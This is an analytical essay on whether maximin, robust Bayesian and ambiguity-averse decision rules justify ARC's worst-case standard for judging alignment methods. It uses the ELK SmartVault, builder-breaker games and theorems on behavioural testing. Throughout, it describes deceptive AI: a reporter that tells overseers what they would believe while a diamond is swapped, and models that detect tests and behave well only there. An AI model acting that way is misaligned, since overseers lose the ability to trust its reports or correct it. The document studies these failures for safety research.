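# Can maximin, robust Bayesian analysis or ambiguity aversion justify judging alignment methods by their worst case?

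## The worst-case standard and the decision problem behind it

An AI alignment method is a procedure for training or deploying an AI system so that it does what its developers intend and does not deceive or harm the people who rely on it. Researchers disagree about how strictly to judge such a method before trusting it with a powerful system. Some, notably at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), apply a worst-case standard, rejecting a method as soon as anyone can describe a world, however improbable, that fits all the evidence and in which the method produces a dangerous AI.

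Most practical decisions tolerate some chance of failure, so the worst-case standard needs a defence. One might come from decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they do not know what will follow from their choices. Several of its approaches give special weight to the worst case: Abraham Wald's maximin rule, robust Bayesian analysis, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's theory of ambiguity aversion. Critics of the standard argue that people who know something about how training works should assign probabilities to the possible worlds and judge by the average outcome. This disagreement matters because a model with a perfect training record might still be dangerous.

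### Why a good training record leaves room for bad behaviour

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable numbers. A training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, changes those numbers step by step until the network's outputs score well on a set of examples. Many different settings of the numbers give the same outputs on those examples but different outputs on other inputs, so the scores do not determine what the network does on other inputs.

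The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned to do something competently that its trainers did not intend. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a cleaner example. They fine-tuned a small language model on 1,500 transcripts of multiple-choice questions, each with a label, A or B, at the top. Half the transcripts showed a character called Alice, who answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. The other half showed Bob, who does the reverse. The model learned to answer as each character about half the time. The researchers then trained it further on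 A questions only, with a reward for each correct answer. Accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero. The reward had selected Alice's behaviour, including her refusals under B, which a developer who looked only at the A scores would have missed.

That experiment shows that a model can succeed in training and still fail elsewhere. Because the researchers planted the failure, the experiment is no evidence of how often such failures occur when nobody plants them.

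Evidence on ordinary training is more mixed. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models towards one of 24 traits at a time and measured the effect on the others. The side effects were typically about a quarter as large as the intended effect, and some were unwelcome. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Forecasts of these side effects were better than chance but far from perfect. The best predictor was the effect of the same fine-tuning on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71, while Claude Opus 5.5, given only descriptions of the experiment, reached about 0.35. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more encouraging. It covers agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested in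 more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and its prediction method fits the results well. Developers therefore know something about how training generalises, but they are far from being able to infer it from the training record.

### The SmartVault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for ARC by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), gives the best-known version of the problem. It describes a building, the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the machinery, so an AI does it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes what the camera has shown so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to human judges.

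The video can look good even if the diamond is not safe. Many of the sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. But the predictor must in some sense have represented the swap, or it could not have predicted so accurately what the camera would show afterwards. The "latent knowledge" of the title is information of this kind, which the model has but its ordinary output does not reveal.

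The obvious remedy is to add a second output to the model, which the report calls the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The developers can only train it on cases where they know the answer, so they use easy scenarios, in which a weak AI is in control and anyone could spot its crude attempts at tampering. They hope the reporter will keep answering honestly when the scenarios get hard.

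Two quite different reporters would pass this training:

- The **direct translator** takes what the predictor has worked out about the room and puts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator checks those points for the diamond and answers accordingly.
- The **human simulator** takes only the video and the list of actions, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

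Suppose the AI finds a plan that replaces the diamond with a perfect fake. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. But the training data contains no such plan. In every training example, what a person would believe matches the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. If the human labels contain mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and scores higher than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set label errors aside, since the difficulty remains even if the labels are flawless. They do not claim to know which reporter gradient descent would find.

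The distinction is still in use; *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, uses it to introduce its own training proposal. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They replace the human with any evaluator that rewards answers matching its own best guess, and assume that it makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. If the training strategy does not distinguish between the agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. Their example is a model that labels computer code as correct or faulty, trained on an engineer's labels, all of which are right. The model might learn to predict whether code is correct or what the engineer would say, and these predictions differ only on code whose faults are too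 subtle for the engineer to see.

The theorem shows that the bad outcome is compatible with perfect feedback, but not how probable it is. The premise of indifference is also strong, because a real training process has an inductive bias, a tendency to find some of the models that fit its data rather than others. The theorem does not rule out a bias towards honesty or one towards dishonesty.

### The builder-breaker game

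ARC's way of testing ideas against cases like this is a game for two players, though one researcher can play both. The builder wants a training strategy that works and the breaker wants to show that it does not. A round goes as follows, with the SmartVault moves in brackets:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. (Train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.)
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. (The predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities, and the two nets differ.)
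3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to find in that world. (The direct translator.)
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could find instead. (The human simulator.)
5. The builder may contest the scenario, by asking for more detail and exposing a contradiction in it, or by arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins at step 5, the breaker has to think of another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder has to think of another strategy.

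In the next round of the SmartVault game, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault by hand and try to fool other people who are watching. The operator knows what happened, so they can label the answers correctly even where the observers would be fooled. A reporter that simulates an observer now gets some training questions wrong, which looks like progress. The breaker responds with a better simulator that reasons as well as possible with human concepts and checks for every trick a human operator could think of. It passes the new training too, but still misses an attack that depends on physics no human understands.

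The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contain another exchange of this kind. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for instance with changes in the predictor's internal state. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a possible world that fits the video, then answers as if that world were real. Its answers vary enough to earn the reward without being any more honest.

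The breaker's counterexample counts only if the bad answer is unambiguously wrong and the model understands the question and knows better. Christiano and colleagues also set aside silly counterexamples, such as a reporter that is accurate except in one particular year. Exactly where to draw the line between legitimate and illegitimate test cases is contested, but being improbable does not make a test case illegitimate.

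### The standard, stated exactly

Christiano and colleagues grant that no real network will reason by tidy inference on a single Bayes net. They keep this test case anyway because it is logically consistent and physically possible. If the predictor happens to work that way, "regardless of how likely that is", their training strategy "is not allowed to fail". They reject a proposed solution "as soon as we've identified any case where it fails".

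Christiano's essay *My research methodology* (2021) applies the same rule to training on human feedback. He describes an AI that quietly gathers resources and uses them to stage convincing false scenes for the cameras. He thinks something like this is pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. But he rejects the method because the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world, and he would not need to estimate its probability to do so. He also rejects methods that are uncompetitive, meaning too expensive compared with the unsafe alternative, so a method cannot pass just by being expensive. He knows that this is a high bar, and guesses that there is a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a method for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story.

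Call a world data-consistent if it is a full description of how things might be that contradicts none of the evidence the evaluator has. Let *W* be the set of all data-consistent worlds. Then the worst-case standard is:

> An alignment method *m* passes if and only if, for every world *w* in *W*, *m* does not fail in *w*.

The definition doesn't include probabilities, so a failure in a world with probability one in a million counts as much as a failure in a world with probability one in two. A method that fails in one world gets the same verdict as a method that fails in all of them. Since nobody can inspect all of *W*, a pass is provisional and means only that people have looked hard for a failing world and have not found one.

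ARC's researchers use the worst-case standard mainly to decide which ideas to keep working on, for reasons, such as speed, that do not require pessimism. It is much less clear that the standard is right for someone deciding whether to use a method. That person must choose among several actions, including doing nothing, and "pass" and "fail" may be too coarse to guide the choice.

### Options, worlds, outcomes and probabilities

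*Decision Theory* (Bradley 2014) sets out the standard vocabulary for such choices. A person has a set of options, which are things they could do. What follows from each option depends on facts outside their control. A complete specification of the relevant facts is a state of the world, or here just a world. Each pair of an option and a world has an outcome, so the problem can be written as a table with a row for each option and a column for each world. Comparing outcomes requires numbers for how good they are, called utilities.

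In Bradley's example, someone with an appointment can walk or take a bus. Walking makes them a little late whatever happens, which has a value of −1. The bus gets them there early in light traffic (1) and very late in heavy traffic (−2). If heavy traffic has a probability of one half, the expected value of the bus, that is, the average of its outcomes with each weighted by its probability, is

(−2 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.5) = −0.5.

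This is better than −1, so a person who maximizes expected value takes the bus. They would switch to walking if the probability of heavy traffic rose above two thirds. In general, an option with outcome values *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ in worlds with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ has an expected value of *p*₁*u*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ.

All this presupposes that the probabilities are available. A probability distribution over worlds that someone holds before a given piece of evidence arrives is their prior, and the evidence then changes it. Where the prior should come from is an old dispute. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, trace one side of it to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated situations with known or calculable probabilities from situations without them. The first kind is now called risk, and roulette is the usual example. The second kind is ambiguity: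 the evidence does not fix the probabilities. (Terms vary. Bradley uses "ambiguity" for cases where the probabilities are partly unknown and "ignorance" for cases where nothing at all is known about the worlds.)

Ambiguity can arise even on medical questions where doctors have many past cases to draw on. Gilboa and Marinacci imagine a 70-year-old smoker called John and enter his cholesterol and blood pressure into five online calculators of heart-disease risk, all from reputable medical institutions. The results range from 25 to 53 per cent. Bayesians hold that John should settle on a probability of his own and act on it, and they have theorems showing that anyone whose choices satisfy certain plausible conditions will behave as if they had done so. Gilboa and Marinacci object that the theorems do not determine which probability John should settle on.

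An evaluator who wonders whether training will produce the direct translator or the human simulator is in a worse position than John. The experiments above provide some relevant evidence, but there is no long series of superhuman vault-keepers from which to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

### Whose rule is in question

The SmartVault AI uses one decision rule to search for actions with good predicted results, and a designer could make that rule more cautious. The evaluator needs another rule to decide whether to train and deploy the AI at all. The question here is only about the evaluator's rule. An evaluator can be very pessimistic about a method that builds a bold maximiser, or quite relaxed about one that builds a cautious AI, so an argument for making one rule cautious does not automatically apply to the other.

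### The table

The evaluator's problem can be cut down to two worlds and three options.

In world 1, ordinary training generalises as its developers hope, so if they run it, they get the direct translator. In world 2, if they run it, they get the human simulator. Both descriptions are conditional because worlds must be causally independent of the option chosen. Bradley points out that the standard theory, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, requires this so that the same probabilities apply to every row. "The vault contains a dishonest AI" would break this condition because the evaluator can make it false by not building one, whereas the evaluator's choice doesn't affect whether ordinary training would produce a dishonest AI.

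Option A is the ordinary method. Option B is a hardened method, which might include extra sensors, human operators who try to fool the observers, and tight limits on what the AI can do. It costs more, and it reduces the damage in world 2 without removing it. Option C is not to deploy the AI and to guard the diamond some other way.

| Option | World 1: training generalises as hoped | World 2: training yields the human simulator |
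|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary method | 100 | 0 |
| B: hardened method | 80 | 30 |
| C: do not deploy | 50 | 50 |

Higher numbers are better. Zero has no special meaning, and adding the same amount to every entry would not alter the problem.

In this version the worst that can happen is something like the loss of a diamond. That is not what worries ARC. Christiano and colleagues say that each of their counterexamples can be traced back to a situation in which a powerful AI "deliberately and irreversibly disempowers humanity". A second version of the table therefore changes one entry:

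| Option | World 1: training generalises as hoped | World 2: training yields the human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary method | 100 | −1000 |
| B: hardened method | 80 | 30 |
| C: do not deploy | 50 | 50 |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them. The second table assumes that hardening still contains the damage when the AI is capable of catastrophe, which a pessimist might well deny. It also assumes that not deploying is equally safe in both worlds, which is doubtful if a less careful developer would deploy instead. Using only two columns is a drastic simplification, since training could go wrong to varying degrees and in ways unrelated to human simulators.

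Even so, the choice is hard in both versions of the table, because option A is the best of the three in world 1 and option C is the best in world 2. The evaluator cannot tell from the training record which column is the right one, because the two reporters gave the same answer to every question in it.

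## Which worlds count as consistent with the evidence

Adding one column to the table can reverse a worst-case verdict. Suppose there is a world 3, in which the hardened method also produces a human simulator that can get past the extra sensors and the limits on what the AI can do. If the stakes are catastrophic, option B scores −1000 in that column. Option B avoids disaster in worlds 1 and 2, so it fails the worst-case standard only if the evaluator includes world 3.

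The standard is therefore only as clear as the rule for deciding which worlds to include. "Contradicts none of the evidence" could cover any failure story that nobody has refuted, any value that a statistician would not reject, or whatever would remain possible even with unlimited data. These readings include different worlds, so different methods fail under each.

### Stories that nobody has refuted

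In Christiano's essay on methodology, a method fails if someone can tell a plausible story in which it leads to a dangerous AI. In the discussion below the essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano can tell that a story is compelling enough to send him back to look for another algorithm. Christiano replied that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible", which puts the burden of proof on whoever defends the method.

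Christiano still tests a story before accepting it. He starts with a trivial one (the algorithm failed and then something bad happened) and adds detail about what kind of model training produced, why that model did well on the training examples, and why it later did harm. At each step he looks for a contradiction, for instance by showing that some other model would have scored better, so training would have found that one instead. If the details are consistent with each other and with everything he knows about the world, he accepts the story and gives up the method.

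Shah doubted that this excludes much. In his example, the designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider, and the rule fails when the overlooked one arises. Since no designer can think of everything, this story seems to be available against any method. Christiano answered that he would want to know what about the rule and the circumstance makes the AI kill people. But he agreed that deciding when a story has enough detail takes discretion, because nobody can fill in a model's parameters one by one. Shah said that he could not yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions about this. The reliance on discretion is awkward for a standard that rejects a method over a single counterexample, since two careful people could apply it to the same method and reach opposite verdicts.

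Another commenter tried to locate Christiano's approach on a scale of five grades, according to what it takes to satisfy the evaluator:

1. **Naive:** there is a story about how the method works.
2. **Typical-case:** the evaluator has tried hard to think of ways the method could fail, and failure still does not seem the most likely outcome.
3. **Worst-case:** the evaluator has tried hard and cannot think of any plausible failure.
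4. **Ordinary paranoia:** the evaluator cannot think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. **Security mindset:** in addition, the evaluator can write out an argument that the method will not fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter took Christiano's approach to be the third grade, and pointed out that its position depends on the word "plausible". A loose reading moves it towards ordinary paranoia and a strict one moves it towards typical-case. The two methods in the table show how much this matters:

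| Grade | A: ordinary method | B: hardened method |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | passes | passes |
| Typical-case | passes if worlds 2 and 3 seem unlikely | passes if world 3 seems unlikely |
| Worst-case | fails if world 2 is plausible | fails if world 3 is plausible |
| Ordinary paranoia | fails | fails if world 3 is possible at all |
| Security mindset | fails | fails unless someone can also argue convincingly that it is safe |

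Christiano replied that he does not see the third and fourth grades as very different. He thinks plausibility is a spectrum and sees no need to draw a firm line on it. In his view, the most plausible remaining failure can become less plausible over time, and the goal is to make it "obviously completely implausible". He regards the fifth grade as the same methodology with a more distant stopping point.

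This is a reasonable answer for a researcher, who can always go on to the next failure story. It is less useful to someone who must decide this month whether to deploy option B, because that decision depends on where the line falls. If plausibility comes in degrees, it looks like a rough kind of probability. Someone applying the worst-case standard would then use probability to decide which worlds to admit, but ignore it afterwards.

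### Confidence sets

Statisticians decide what remains possible more mechanically. *Decision making with imprecise probabilistic information* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2004) describes the common practice of treating every value inside a 95 per cent confidence interval as "possible". The procedure for constructing the interval captures the true value in at least 95 per cent of repeated uses. Roughly, it keeps the values that would not make the observed data too surprising.

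Suppose a reporter answers 300 easy questions, drawn at random, and gets them all right. If its true error rate were *p*, the probability of this would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1 per cent this is about 0.05, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate runs from zero to about 1 per cent. If it had answered 3,000 questions and got them all right, the interval would run to about 0.1 per cent. The evaluator has to choose the confidence level, and a higher level leaves more error rates consistent with the evidence. At 99 per cent confidence, the interval after 300 correct answers runs to about 1.5 per cent.

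The example shows two ways a world can be improbable. It may have been improbable before anyone looked at the evidence, or it may make the evidence improbable. A reporter that gets half of all easy questions wrong could still answer 300 in a row correctly, with a probability of about one in 10⁹⁰. This is logically possible, so an evaluator who admits every logically possible world can never learn anything from a test. A confidence set excludes such a world without using a prior, because the calculation needs only the probability of the data in each world. The worst-case standard ignores how improbable a world was beforehand but needs some way to account for how improbable it makes the evidence, so a confidence set is a natural way to make the standard more precise.

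However, a confidence set does not exclude world 2. The human simulator answers every easy question correctly, so a perfect record on easy questions is expected in that world. The interval above is for the error rate on easy questions and does not cover the hard ones, where the danger lies.

### The identified set

Partial identification, a branch of statistics that the economist Charles Manski did much to develop, studies which values would remain possible even with an infinite sample. These values form the identified set. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, gives a simple case. A policymaker wants to know the effect of a policy in one population, but the available study measures it in another. The policymaker knows that the two effects differ by at most 1. If the measured effect is 2, the effect in the first population could be anything from 1 to 3. Adding more participants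 to the study would make the estimate of 2 more precise, but it would not narrow the range around it.

The same reasoning applies to the reporter. Suppose 90 per cent of the questions it will be asked in use are easy and 10 per cent are too hard for anyone to check. Unlimited testing on easy questions shows that it never gets those wrong. Its error rate on the hard questions could still be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so its overall error rate could be anything from 0 to 10 per cent.

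The evaluator can narrow the range only by making an assumption. If they assume that the error rate on hard questions is at most 5 percentage points higher than on easy ones, the overall rate is at most 0.5 per cent. But the test data cannot confirm that assumption, because it concerns the questions nobody can check. The identified set therefore depends on both the data and the evaluator's assumptions. If a single wrong answer about a hard case could be catastrophic, even the narrower range contains worlds in which the method fails. The method would pass only if the evaluator's assumptions ruled out every such world.

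### A theorem about passing tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies this idea to the testing of AI systems. An evaluator runs a finite programme of tests, *E*. Each test produces a history, which is a record of the evaluator's inputs and the AI's responses. A hypothesis, θ, specifies how the AI would respond in every possible history, including those that no test reaches. The AI may also pick up a signal, *z*, that correlates with being under test, such as a typical style of question. Two definitions follow:

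- Hypotheses θ and θ′ are **behaviourally equivalent** under *E* if they give every possible set of test results the same probability, so that *P*_θ(*D*) = *P*_θ′(*D*) for every data set *D* that the tests could produce.
- The **indistinguishability set** of θ under *E* contains all the hypotheses that are behaviourally equivalent to θ.

The theorem makes three assumptions. First, the evaluator observes behaviour only on a finite set of histories. Second, the AI's behaviour depends on *z* under some of the hypotheses considered. Third, two hypotheses, θ and θ′, imply the same behaviour on all the tested histories but different behaviour on some others. Then θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent under *E*, so no test of this kind can establish which of them is true.

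The probability of a given history depends on how likely the evaluator is to give each input, how likely the AI is to give each response, and which signals occur during testing. By the third assumption, all of these are the same under θ and θ′. The test results therefore have the same probability under both hypotheses, so no analysis of them can tell the two apart better than chance.

The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the third assumption. The second makes the third believable, since an AI that can detect tests could easily behave well in all of them and badly elsewhere. It need not do so on purpose. Santos-Grueiro includes both models that behave well strategically to pass and brittle models that go wrong when some familiar feature of the tests is missing, because the tests cannot distinguish them.

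Santos-Grueiro describes the result as conditional, not a universal impossibility. The third assumption may be false if an inductive bias or some other constraint determines how the AI behaves outside the tests. The theorem also does not measure how probable the bad hypotheses are. Like Friedl and colleagues' theorem about simulated evaluators, it shows that a perfect record is consistent with a dangerous AI. Under the worst-case standard, that is enough to fail any method supported only by a finite set of behavioural tests. People who don't apply that standard will want to know how much weight the dangerous hypotheses deserve.

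### Why more data of the same kind does not help

One might hope that probabilities would settle the matter as evidence accumulates. In many problems they do, and people who start with different priors end up close together after seeing enough data. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, shows why that fails to happen here. For worlds 1 and 2 and data *D*, it can be written as

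*P*(world 1 | *D*) / *P*(world 2 | *D*) = [*P*(world 1) / *P*(world 2)] × [*P*(*D* | world 1) / *P*(*D* | world 2)].

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, meaning how much more probable world 1 is than world 2 given the data. The first factor on the right is the prior odds. The second is how much more probable the data are in world 1 than in world 2. If the data are equally probable in both, this factor is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. An evaluator who starts at 4 to 1 in favour of world 1 is then still at 4 to 1 after a million training examples, and a colleague who starts at 1 to 4 is still at 1 to 4.

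Even a slight difference in prediction would change this. If each correct answer had a probability of 1 in world 1 and 0.99 in world 2, then 1,000 correct answers would multiply the odds in favor of world 1 by about 23,000.

We can add a world 0, in which training goes visibly wrong and the reporter answers one in ten easy questions incorrectly. The reporter then answers 100 easy questions correctly.

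| World | Prior | Probability of 100 correct answers | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: visible errors | 0.5 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| 1: generalises as hoped | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2: human simulator | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The test was informative because it all but eliminated world 0, in which the developers would have noticed the problem. This doubled the probability of world 2 but did not change the evaluator's 4 to 1 ratio between worlds 1 and 2.

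Economists face the same difficulty with models whose data fix only a range for the quantity of interest. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) makes the general point that the data are equally probable under every value in this range, called the identified set, so they never revise the evaluator's prior within it, even in the limit of infinite data. However, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) proves that, under suitable conditions, beliefs about where the identified set lies do converge on the truth.

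Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, divide the prior into two parts. The first covers what the data can reveal, such as the error rate on easy questions. For this part they keep a single prior, which the data will correct. The second covers what would remain unknown even if the first part were known, such as the error rate on hard questions. For this part they use every prior consistent with the identified set. Each prior gives its own posterior, and the evaluator reports the whole range.

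In the example, the evaluator keeps the prior of 0.5 for world 0 and allows any division of the other 0.5 between worlds 1 and 2. After 100 correct answers, the posterior probability of world 2 lies anywhere between 0 and 0.99997. This wide range is useful because it separates what the test established, that world 0 is practically out of the question, from what the evaluator assumed. The 0.2 in the table came entirely from the prior ratio of 4 to 1 between worlds 1 and 2.

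This matters more in some cases than in others. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) concerns a type of model that economists use to trace the effects of economic shocks. In some earlier applications, much of what looked like information in the results came from the part of the prior that data could not revise. But for oil supply shocks, the assumptions already confined the answer to a narrow range, and allowing many priors made little difference. For the reporter, the range on hard questions is as wide as it could be.

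### Evidence of another kind

The evaluator needs evidence that would differ between worlds 1 and 2, and the most direct source would be the model's internals. If researchers could see whether the reporter uses the predictor's model of the room or a model of what a viewer would believe, the two worlds would no longer fit the evidence equally well. Santos-Grueiro agrees that evidence beyond inputs and outputs would restore verifiability, but considers it an open problem to show that a given internal feature indicates lasting alignment rather than behavior that appears only in tests.

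Mistakes in the labels can also help the evaluator distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator, because only the simulator reproduces people's mistakes. If an audit later reveals that some labels were wrong, the evaluator can check how the reporter answered those questions. This test can expose a reporter that simulates the original labellers, but it could miss the better simulator from the builder-breaker game, which is harder to fool than the labellers were.

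Evaluators can also make their tests harder to distinguish from real use. An AI can only behave differently in the two settings if something it observes differs between them, and Santos-Grueiro turns this into a bound. Let *I* be the mutual information between what the AI observes and the setting it is in, a measure of how much its observations reveal about whether it is under test. If testing and real use are equally likely, then

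*V* ≤ √(2*I*),

where *V* is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any action or group of actions. If the observations reveal nothing, *I* is zero and behaviour must be the same in both. But the square root makes the bound weak in practice. With *I* in natural units, perfect detection corresponds to about 0.69, and a leak of only 0.005 still allows a difference of 10 percentage points. To get that down to 1 point, the evaluator would have to reduce the leak by a factor of 100. A difference of 1 point could still be far too much if the action in question is disabling the cameras. And in the SmartVault the leak is partly built in, because the situations that matter most involve plans that no person can follow, and the developers cannot label such plans for a test.

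Finally, the evaluator can narrow the set of worlds with better-supported assumptions. Experiments on how training generalises in other models might justify a limit on how much worse the reporter does on hard questions. These experiments would provide evidence about training in general, which the reporter's own record cannot provide.

### From a set of worlds to a set of priors

So far the set has mostly been a set of worlds, but Giacomini and Kitagawa's method uses a set of priors over those worlds. The two are easy to confuse and can lead to very different decisions.

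In the extreme case where the evaluator admits every possible prior over the worlds in *W*, including those that put all the probability on a single world, an option's lowest expected value equals its value in the worst world. An average can't be lower than the lowest value in it, and the prior that puts all the probability on the worst world gives exactly that value. If the evaluator excludes some priors, the lowest expected value may rise, even if every world remains possible.

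Lim's policy example shows how far it can rise. Suppose the policymaker has not yet seen the study. It will show an effect of either −2 or 2, so the effect that matters lies either between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3. Rejecting the policy has a value of 0. The value of approving it depends on what the policymaker takes the worst of:

| The policymaker considers | Worst value of approving |
|---|---|
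| every possible effect | −3 |
| every prior that gives each range a probability of one half | −1 |
| only those of these priors on which the average effect is zero | 0 |

The same effects are possible in all three rows. A cautious policymaker rejects the policy in the first two rows and is indifferent between approving and rejecting it in the third.

The worst value also depends on when the policymaker applies the rule, which is Lim's main concern. With the priors in the last row, a policymaker who judges the policy before the study gets a worst value of 0. One who waits for the result, and then takes the worst prior separately for each result, gets −1 on average if the study is perfectly reliable. The link between the two ranges held the average effect at zero, and choosing a prior separately for each result ignores that link. Lim therefore recommends the second procedure only for sets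 of priors with a particular structure, which Giacomini and Kitagawa's set has and the last row's set lacks.

Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) argue in *Attitude toward imprecise information* that a cautious person need not use every prior that fits their information. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, a person evaluates options by the worst prior in a set. Gajdos and colleagues point out that this theory leaves the person's information out of the model, so it does not imply that the set must contain every prior the information allows. Using all of them is an extremely pessimistic attitude to imprecise information, and other attitudes are possible.

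In their own model, information comes as a set of priors *P*, and the person selects a smaller or equal set from it. Someone who selects all of *P* judges each option by the worst prior that the information permits. Someone who selects a single prior maximizes expected value. In a more specific version, *P* has a central prior, and a weight *k* between 0 and 1 measures how much the person dislikes imprecision. The value of an option is

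*k* × (lowest expected value over *P*) + (1 − *k*) × (expected value under the central prior).

Suppose a bet pays 1 if a ball drawn from an urn is black, and the urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. The bet's lowest expected value is 0, and its expected value under the central prior is 0.5. Among people with the same information about the urn, the bet is therefore worth 0 to someone with *k* = 1, 0.25 to someone with *k* = 0.5, and 0.5 to someone with *k* = 0.

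Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud made a similar argument about climate policy. Scientists have narrowed the range of possible effects of emissions on temperature but have not settled on one answer. If policymakers had to judge each policy by the worst case in that range, they would have to choose the most conservative policy, whatever their society's attitude to uncertainty. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud think that attitude should matter, and that two societies with the same evidence may reasonably choose different policies. Similarly, an evaluator of alignment methods could accept that world 2 fits the evidence and still decline to judge the methods by that world alone.

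The weak point of the formula is the central prior. For the urn, symmetry suggests one half, but symmetry depends on how one lists the possibilities. If the evaluator lists only worlds 1 and 2 and has no information about their probabilities, the central prior gives the human simulator a probability of one half. If the evaluator splits world 2 into one version where the reporter simulates a careless viewer and another where it simulates a careful one, that probability rises to two thirds, even though the evaluator has learned nothing.

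## Wald's maximin rule

If nobody can say where a central prior should come from, the evaluator might prefer a rule that doesn't need one. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed such a rule between 1939 and 1950. He wanted people to be able to use statistics to choose actions as well as to draw conclusions.

*From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli 2011) describes a wartime case that shaped Wald's work. In 1943 a US Navy captain complained that tests of new ways to fire naval shells used far too many rounds. An experienced officer could often see after a few hundred that the new method was clearly better or worse, but the statisticians' design required finishing the experiment. Wald devised a test that decides after each round whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it or fire again. His general theory treats every statistical problem this way, as a choice of what to observe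 and how to act on it.

### Loss, risk and the minimax rule

The theory has four ingredients:

- **Worlds and actions.** One of the worlds is the true one, but the decision-maker doesn't know which.
- **Loss.** *L*(*w*, *a*) is how bad it is to take action *a* if world *w* is true.
- **Decision functions.** A decision function δ is a complete plan, which specifies an action for every set of observations the decision-maker might make.
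- **Risk.** *R*(*w*, δ) is the expected loss from following δ if *w* is true, plus the expected cost of the observations.

A decision function has a separate risk in each world, and one plan is often better in some worlds while another is better in the rest. To compare them, Wald proposed looking at each plan's highest risk. The minimax rule is to choose the δ for which

max over *w* of *R*(*w*, δ)

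is as small as possible. If outcomes are gains instead of losses, the same rule is called maximin, and it selects the option whose lowest payoff is highest. In the evaluator's table it selects option C:

| Option | World 1: training generalises as hoped | World 2: training yields the human simulator | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary method | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B: hardened method | 80 | 30 | 30 |
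| C: do not deploy | 50 | 50 | **50** |

In the catastrophic version of the table, A's worst payoff falls to −1000 and C still wins. The hardened method avoids catastrophe in both worlds, so it loses to C only because its worst payoff is 30 and C's is 50.

In his 1950 book, Wald described the minimax choice as generally "a reasonable solution" when no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it (quoted in Gilboa and Schmeidler 1986, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*). He did not say that it was the only reasonable solution, or that people who have a prior should ignore it. According to Giocoli, he valued the rule largely for the theorems it helped him prove.

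### Least favourable priors and the complete class theorem

Some of those theorems connect the minimax rule to the priors it was meant to avoid. Let *p* be the probability of world 2. The expected values of the three options are then

- A: 100 − 100*p*
- B: 80 − 50*p*
- C: 50

Option A has the highest expected value if *p*, the probability of world 2, is below 0.4, B does if *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6, and C does if *p* is above 0.6. Maximin also selects C, so an evaluator who follows it makes the same choice as one who maximizes expected value and thinks *p* is above 0.6.

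The value of the best option also changes with *p*. It is 100 when *p* is 0, 60 when *p* is 0.4, and 50 whenever *p* is 0.6 or more. A prior that makes this value as low as possible is called least favourable, so here every prior with *p* of at least 0.6 is least favourable. Under fairly general conditions, a minimax choice also maximises expected value under a least favourable prior, so the decision-maker in effect acts on the most discouraging beliefs available.

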